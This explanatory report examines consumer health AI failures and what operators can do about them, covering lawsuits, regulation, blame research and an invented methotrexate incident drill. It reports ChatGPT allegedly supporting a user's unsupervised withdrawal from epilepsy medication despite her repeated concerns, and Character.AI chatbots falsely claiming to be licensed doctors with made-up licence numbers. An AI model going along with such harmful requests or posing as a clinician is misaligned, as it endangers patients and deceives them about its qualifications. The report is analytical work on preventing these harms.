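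Babylon Health, a London company with an AI symptom checker, claimed in 2018 that its AI had scored 81 percent on sample questions from the exam for British GPs, above an average pass mark of 72 percent. *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers* (Fraser, Coiera and Wong, 2018) found no convincing evidence that the AI would outperform doctors in realistic conditions, and warned that it might do significantly worse. David Watkins, a hospital cancer specialist, spent years posting examples of the symptom checker's unsafe advice, and in 2020 the company publicly called him a troll. Babylon was worth about $4.2 billion when it listed on the stock market in 2021 and collapsed in August 2023. It had been losing a great deal of money, so the collapse can't be attributed to its accuracy claims.

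In January 2026, the *Guardian* reported that Google's AI search summaries had included advice for people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat food, the opposite of what specialists recommend, and normal ranges for liver tests that did not account for age or sex. Google replied that its clinicians had found much of the information accurate and well sourced, but removed the summaries for some of the liver test searches. The newspaper showed a risk of harm but did not identify anyone who had been injured.

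### The death of Bowen Wan

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had severe epilepsy and took lamotrigine to prevent seizures. After Amazon told her in November 2025 that it would lay her off, she worried that the drug was affecting her speech and would hurt her in job interviews. In January 2026 she asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, about lowering her dose. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Helped Woman Quit Seizure Medication in 25 Days Then Told Her* reports that ChatGPT first suggested consulting a doctor but later supported going from 400 milligrams a day to zero without a doctor. She died on 12 February. Her father later found the conversations, and her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October.

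The medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. A test after she died found lamotrigine at about a fifth of the minimum therapeutic level, according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death after epilepsy* (2026). The *New York Times* reviewed more than 270,000 messages and found that she raised concerns about the reduction at least 158 times. ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but mostly did not, according to Cox Media Group's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026), which cites the *Times* report.

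No court has decided whether the advice caused her death or whether OpenAI is liable. The low drug level fits the family's account, but NDTV's *Woman Dies After Allegedly Reducing Epilepsy Medication On ChatGPT's Advice* points out that stopping medication does not always lead to this kind of death. The family also alleges that OpenAI was practising medicine unlawfully. An accurate headline would say she died after reducing her medicine with ChatGPT's help, not that ChatGPT killed her.

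OpenAI called her death heartbreaking and said she had used an older version and that newer ones are better at recognising urgent situations. It removed GPT-4o from the consumer app the day after she died. OpenAI's response is a relevant defence of the current product, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the old one.

Other operators that test only short chats in English would miss two problems relevant to this case. Wan was sending more than 1,500 messages a week by 2025, according to the lawsuit. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions (Duffy, 2025, *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on his suicide*). Wan also wrote in Chinese, and her parents allege that OpenAI had not built adequate safeguards for Chinese conversations (TRT Haber, *ChatGPT'nin yanlış yönlendirmesi sonucu nöbet geçirerek ölen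 kadının ebeveynleri OpenAI'a dava açtı*).

Other users and families have made similar claims. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) describes a suit by the family of a student who died after allegedly following ChatGPT's advice on mixing drugs. A man in Florida alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a blood clot in his lungs nearly killed him, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2026). According to Gizmodo, the student's family also wants OpenAI to pause ChatGPT Health, so a complaint about one product can quickly lead to calls to pause another.

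### Health data sent to advertisers

Hims & Hers sells prescription treatments online for conditions such as hair loss and erectile dysfunction, and marketed itself as discreet. Utah, Los Angeles County and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued the company on 29 July 2026. According to National Law Review's *FTC and States Sue Hims & Hers Over Deceptive Health Data Sharing*, the complaint alleges that the company sent Meta and Snap lists of customers identified by condition or treatment, and that tracking tools on its website automatically reported to them what visitors did.

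The complaint also alleges that most customers never got the consultation they expected before the company charged them. Hims & Hers denies wrongdoing. It says the FTC disregarded evidence from a three-year investigation, and that patients can choose how the company uses their data. HealthDay's *FTC Sues Hims & Hers Over Health Privacy And Billing Practices* (2026) reports that the company's shares fell nearly 12 percent that day. They had dropped by as much as 16 percent during trading, according to Insurance Journal's *Hims & Hers Sued by FTC, Utah in Federal Court* (2026). Investors may have expected penalties as well as lost customers. Five more states joined the case on 10 November, according to the FTC (2026).

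The complaint doesn't concern AI, but it is a useful warning for AI services. A user who learns that an app gave an advertiser information about her blood test will probably also doubt the app's medical advice, even if the advice is sound.

### What clinician review could have prevented

| Cause | Case | Would clinician review have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed AI | Koko (disputed) | No. Volunteers already supervised the messages, and the dispute was about consent |
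| Human removed or absent | Tessa | Probably, if an eating disorder specialist had read replies before release |
| Claims beyond the evidence | Babylon | No. Independent testing could have |
| Harm, or a risk of it | Wan, Google | Possibly for Wan. For Google, only by checking common answers in advance |
| Misuse of data | Hims & Hers (alleged) | No |

Clinician review would have helped in at most three of the six cases. It works only when a trained person can see that an answer is wrong and has a practical way to find that answer. Reading all of Wan's 1,500 weekly messages at ten seconds each would have taken about four hours a week for one user. A hard stop on any request to reduce an epilepsy drug could have sent her to a clinician in January, but she would still have had to accept the clinician's advice.

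A privacy officer can list every tracking tool in the app and remove those that send health information to advertisers. Someone outside the marketing team who has access to the study data can check each public claim before release. For example, a company can say that its AI passed an exam, but should not add that the AI is as safe as a doctor.

In the Tessa case, the charity's name was on a service that another company could change. An operator's contracts should require suppliers to give notice of any change to the AI. They should also allow the operator to refuse the change, or at least to keep the old version running until the operator has tested the new one.

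### Enforcement over false claims and data

A regulator can act over what a chatbot claims about itself even if nobody has been hurt. In May 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine filed a complaint against Character Technologies, whose site Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. One of them, "Emilie", allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a made-up licence number. Holland & Knight call this the first action by a state medical board accusing an AI chatbot of practising medicine without authorisation. The company says its characters are fictional and points to its disclaimers, but in many states using a protected title may be enough to break the law.

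*As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) reports that chatbots on five sites besides the one hosting Emilie gave a journalist false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when prompted. An operator can run the same test in an afternoon by asking its own AI, in several ways, whether it is a doctor and where it trained.

Holland & Knight also warn that clinician review may offer little legal protection if it is late or cannot change the recommendation. If a company advertises its doctors, a regulator can check whether they have the power to stop an answer. A health literacy researcher told Haxton (2026), in *ChatGPT Health putting lives at risk*, that in Australia a developer who learns of use outside the intended purpose must either disable that use or seek approval as a medical device.

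The main federal data rule for apps outside HIPAA is the FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024). It counts unauthorised disclosures as breaches, not only hacks, so sending identifiable results to an advertiser without permission can trigger it. The company must generally tell each affected user within 60 days of discovering the breach. It must also tell the FTC, and sometimes the news media if at least 500 people in a state are affected, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Health-app privacy rules are changing*.

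In September 2026 the FTC withdrew its older policy statement on breaches by health apps, but the apps' duty continues under the 2024 rule, which remains in force. The FTC's *Rescission of Policy Statement* gives as one reason for the withdrawal that this rule had superseded the statement. California has gone further with AB 1979, a bill on health chatbots and medical confidentiality that Governor Gavin Newsom has signed.

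### Whom people blame

Company managers have only weak evidence that people will forgive a machine or that a human reviewer will protect the company from blame, and most of that evidence comes from outside health.

*When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021), a marketing paper, reports eight experiments on how consumers react to brands after a harmful error. People reacted less negatively when an algorithm had made the error than when a person had, because they thought the algorithm had less of a mind and was therefore less responsible. But they were less forgiving of algorithms that seemed human, learned from data, did subjective work or interacted with customers. A health chatbot usually has most of these features, so its operator should not count on leniency.

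The same paper found that consumers reacted more negatively when the company said after the error that humans supervised the algorithm than when it said that other technology did. One plausible reason is that a human supervisor gives people somebody to blame. Awad and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern with cars in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. A reviewing doctor differs from a driver because the company chooses her and usually employs her, so people can also blame the company for her mistake.

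An algorithm's error can also damage the reputation of other services. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung found that people lost more confidence in other government AI after a government AI made a mistake than they lost in other officials after an official made one. If people react the same way to errors by health AI, an operator may lose trust because of a competitor's failure. That would give it a reason to publish its own test results before a scandal elsewhere.

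In the closest health study, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked US adults to judge, as jurors, a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. When the abnormality was bleeding in the brain, about 56 percent sided with the patient if no AI was involved, and about 73 percent did if an AI had found the bleeding. When the AI had missed it too, 50 percent sided with the patient, which was not significantly lower than with no AI. An operator whose software warns reviewers about bad drafts should therefore expect people to judge a reviewer more harshly for ignoring a warning than for missing an error without one.

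None of these experiments compared consumer health companies with and without clinician review after the same harmful answer. Oversight may lower blame if people see it as proof of care, or raise it if they feel a doctor should have caught the error. Until somebody tests this, the better reason to pay for review is that it can stop errors, and an operator should not count on it to protect its reputation.

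### One wrong answer, 400 users

The following incident and its numbers are invented. The blood-test app explains how people usually take common medicines, using text that a pharmacist has checked. After the supplier updates the model on a Monday, the AI starts to paraphrase this text and changes the instructions for methotrexate from "once a week" to "once a day". Patients with rheumatoid arthritis or psoriasis take this drug weekly, and taking it daily can fatally damage the bone marrow. Over nine days, 400 users receive the wrong answer.

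1. Detect the error. A clinician reading the weekly 10 percent sample finds it on the second Wednesday. One credible report is enough to start the procedure. The clinician phones the incident lead, a named person with authority to stop the service at any hour, and does not wait for a meeting.
2. Stop the function. The lead turns off every answer about doses, since the same fault may affect other drugs, and the app shows a number for a pharmacist instead. Engineers save the logs and the faulty model version before they change anything. This should take minutes.
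3. Find the affected users. A search for "methotrexate" and "once a day" finds 340 people. The other 60 received different wording, such as "each morning", or an answer in Spanish. To find them, staff read all 1,100 conversations that mention the drug or its brand names. At two minutes each this takes 37 hours, or about three hours for 12 people.
4. Have a clinician contact them. The app immediately sends an urgent message to the 340 and adds the others as staff find them. It tells them not to take another dose until they have spoken to a clinician or pharmacist, and to go to hospital if they have taken extra doses. Clinicians then phone everyone. At ten minutes a call, 400 calls take 67 hours, so 12 clinicians need between five and six hours. They start with people who got the answer earliest or have poor kidney function.
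5. Report to regulators. If the app is a medical device in the US, its maker must generally report a death or serious injury to FDA within 30 days of learning of it. The limit is five working days if the maker must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. In the EU, the limit for a serious incident is 15 days, or less for a death or a serious public health threat. State pilots can set shorter deadlines.
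6. Publish the cause. Within a few days, the operator says what the wrong answer was, how many people received it, how many took extra doses, how staff found it and what will change. If it doesn't yet know the cause, it says so and gives a date for the next update.
7. Decide on restart. A clinician who does not answer to the product team makes this decision in writing, and may decide that the function should not return.

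The calls are the step most likely to go wrong. Suppose that by evening clinicians have reached 340 people, 17 of whom (5 percent) had taken extra doses. At that rate, about three of the other 60 would have too, but the number could be higher because seriously ill people are less likely to answer the phone. Staff should try again that night, then call emergency contacts and the prescribing clinics. A visit by the emergency services is justified for anyone who still can't be reached and had written that they would start taking the drug daily.

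The caller should say plainly that the app was wrong and apologise. Company lawyers may object, since an admission can be used in court. Many US states protect expressions of sympathy from such use, but fewer protect admissions of fault. The operator should therefore agree the wording with its lawyers before any error occurs, so that legal review doesn't delay a call to a patient who needs an urgent blood test.

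A wrong dose is not a data breach, so the 60-day rule does not apply, but warning users about it can cause one. Colleagues may see a phone notification that names the drug, and an email that shows all 400 addresses would reveal who takes it. The notification can read "Urgent: wrong medicine advice", with the details inside the app.

Publishing complete numbers helps prevent misreporting. Haxton wrote that ChatGPT Health gave inaccurate triage advice in more than half of the cases assessed, but the 52 percent figure covered only responses to emergencies. In the methotrexate incident, "400 people received the answer and 17 took extra doses" is harder to distort than "a small number of users were affected".

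Before restarting the app, the operator should be able to reproduce the fault in the saved version and show that the repaired version no longer has it. The best repair here is for the app to display the pharmacist's text word for word, with no AI paraphrase. The operator can then check every drug in the list automatically and, for the first two weeks, have a pharmacist read each answer before release.

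Earlier review would have caught this fault quickly, because the same error kept recurring. If reviewers catch 70 percent of errors and the first catch stops the function, review before release lets through an average of 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.4 wrong answers. If clinicians instead read a 10 percent sample immediately after release, they have a 7 percent chance of catching each wrong answer, so about 14 go out on average. The weekly schedule let 400 through. An operator that can't review a larger sample can still read it every day, which takes no extra clinician time. But these estimates assume that each reviewer's chance of noticing the error is independent of the others'. If the wrong wording looks plausible to all of them, far more answers would get through.

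### The records that must already exist

None of this works unless the app has kept the right records from the start:

| Record | What to keep | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Every message with its time, plus the files and results the AI could see | What the user told the AI and what she received |
| Model version | The exact version, its instructions and any source text it used | Whether the fault came from an update, and who else met it |
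| Reviewer | The name, what was on the screen and when the review began and ended, or a note that nobody reviewed it | Whether a person had a fair chance to catch the error |
| Decision | The AI's advice, any human change with its reason, and what was sent | Who decided, and whether the user got the corrected answer |

In a 2025 case, a 60-year-old man replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT and was hospitalised with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors could not access his chats. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT advice ‘influenced’ man into psychosis, medical journal claims* reports that when the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 a similar question, the answer also mentioned bromide, without a specific health warning. This makes the man's account more believable, but it can't establish what he typed or read. An operator without access to the conversation could neither defend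 itself nor find other people who had received the same advice.

Records should also be hard to alter, so that nobody can add a reviewer's approval after a patient has died.

Keeping every conversation also creates a privacy risk. Character Technologies is now in bankruptcy, and 40 state attorneys general have raised concerns in court about the private conversations it holds, including children's, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). An operator can store names separately from conversations, log each time an employee opens a conversation, and delete conversations after a fixed period. That period must be longer than the time a patient has to sue, which is often two or three years in the US and can be longer for children. The operator should also decide in advance who may receive the records if the company fails or is sold, and tell users.

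A drill is the easiest way to find out whether the records are good enough. Once a quarter, someone picks a random answer from the previous month and asks the team to name everyone who received similar advice, the model version that produced it and the clinician who reviewed it. If that takes three days, then in a real incident some users wrongly told to take methotrexate daily would take three more doses before anyone called them.
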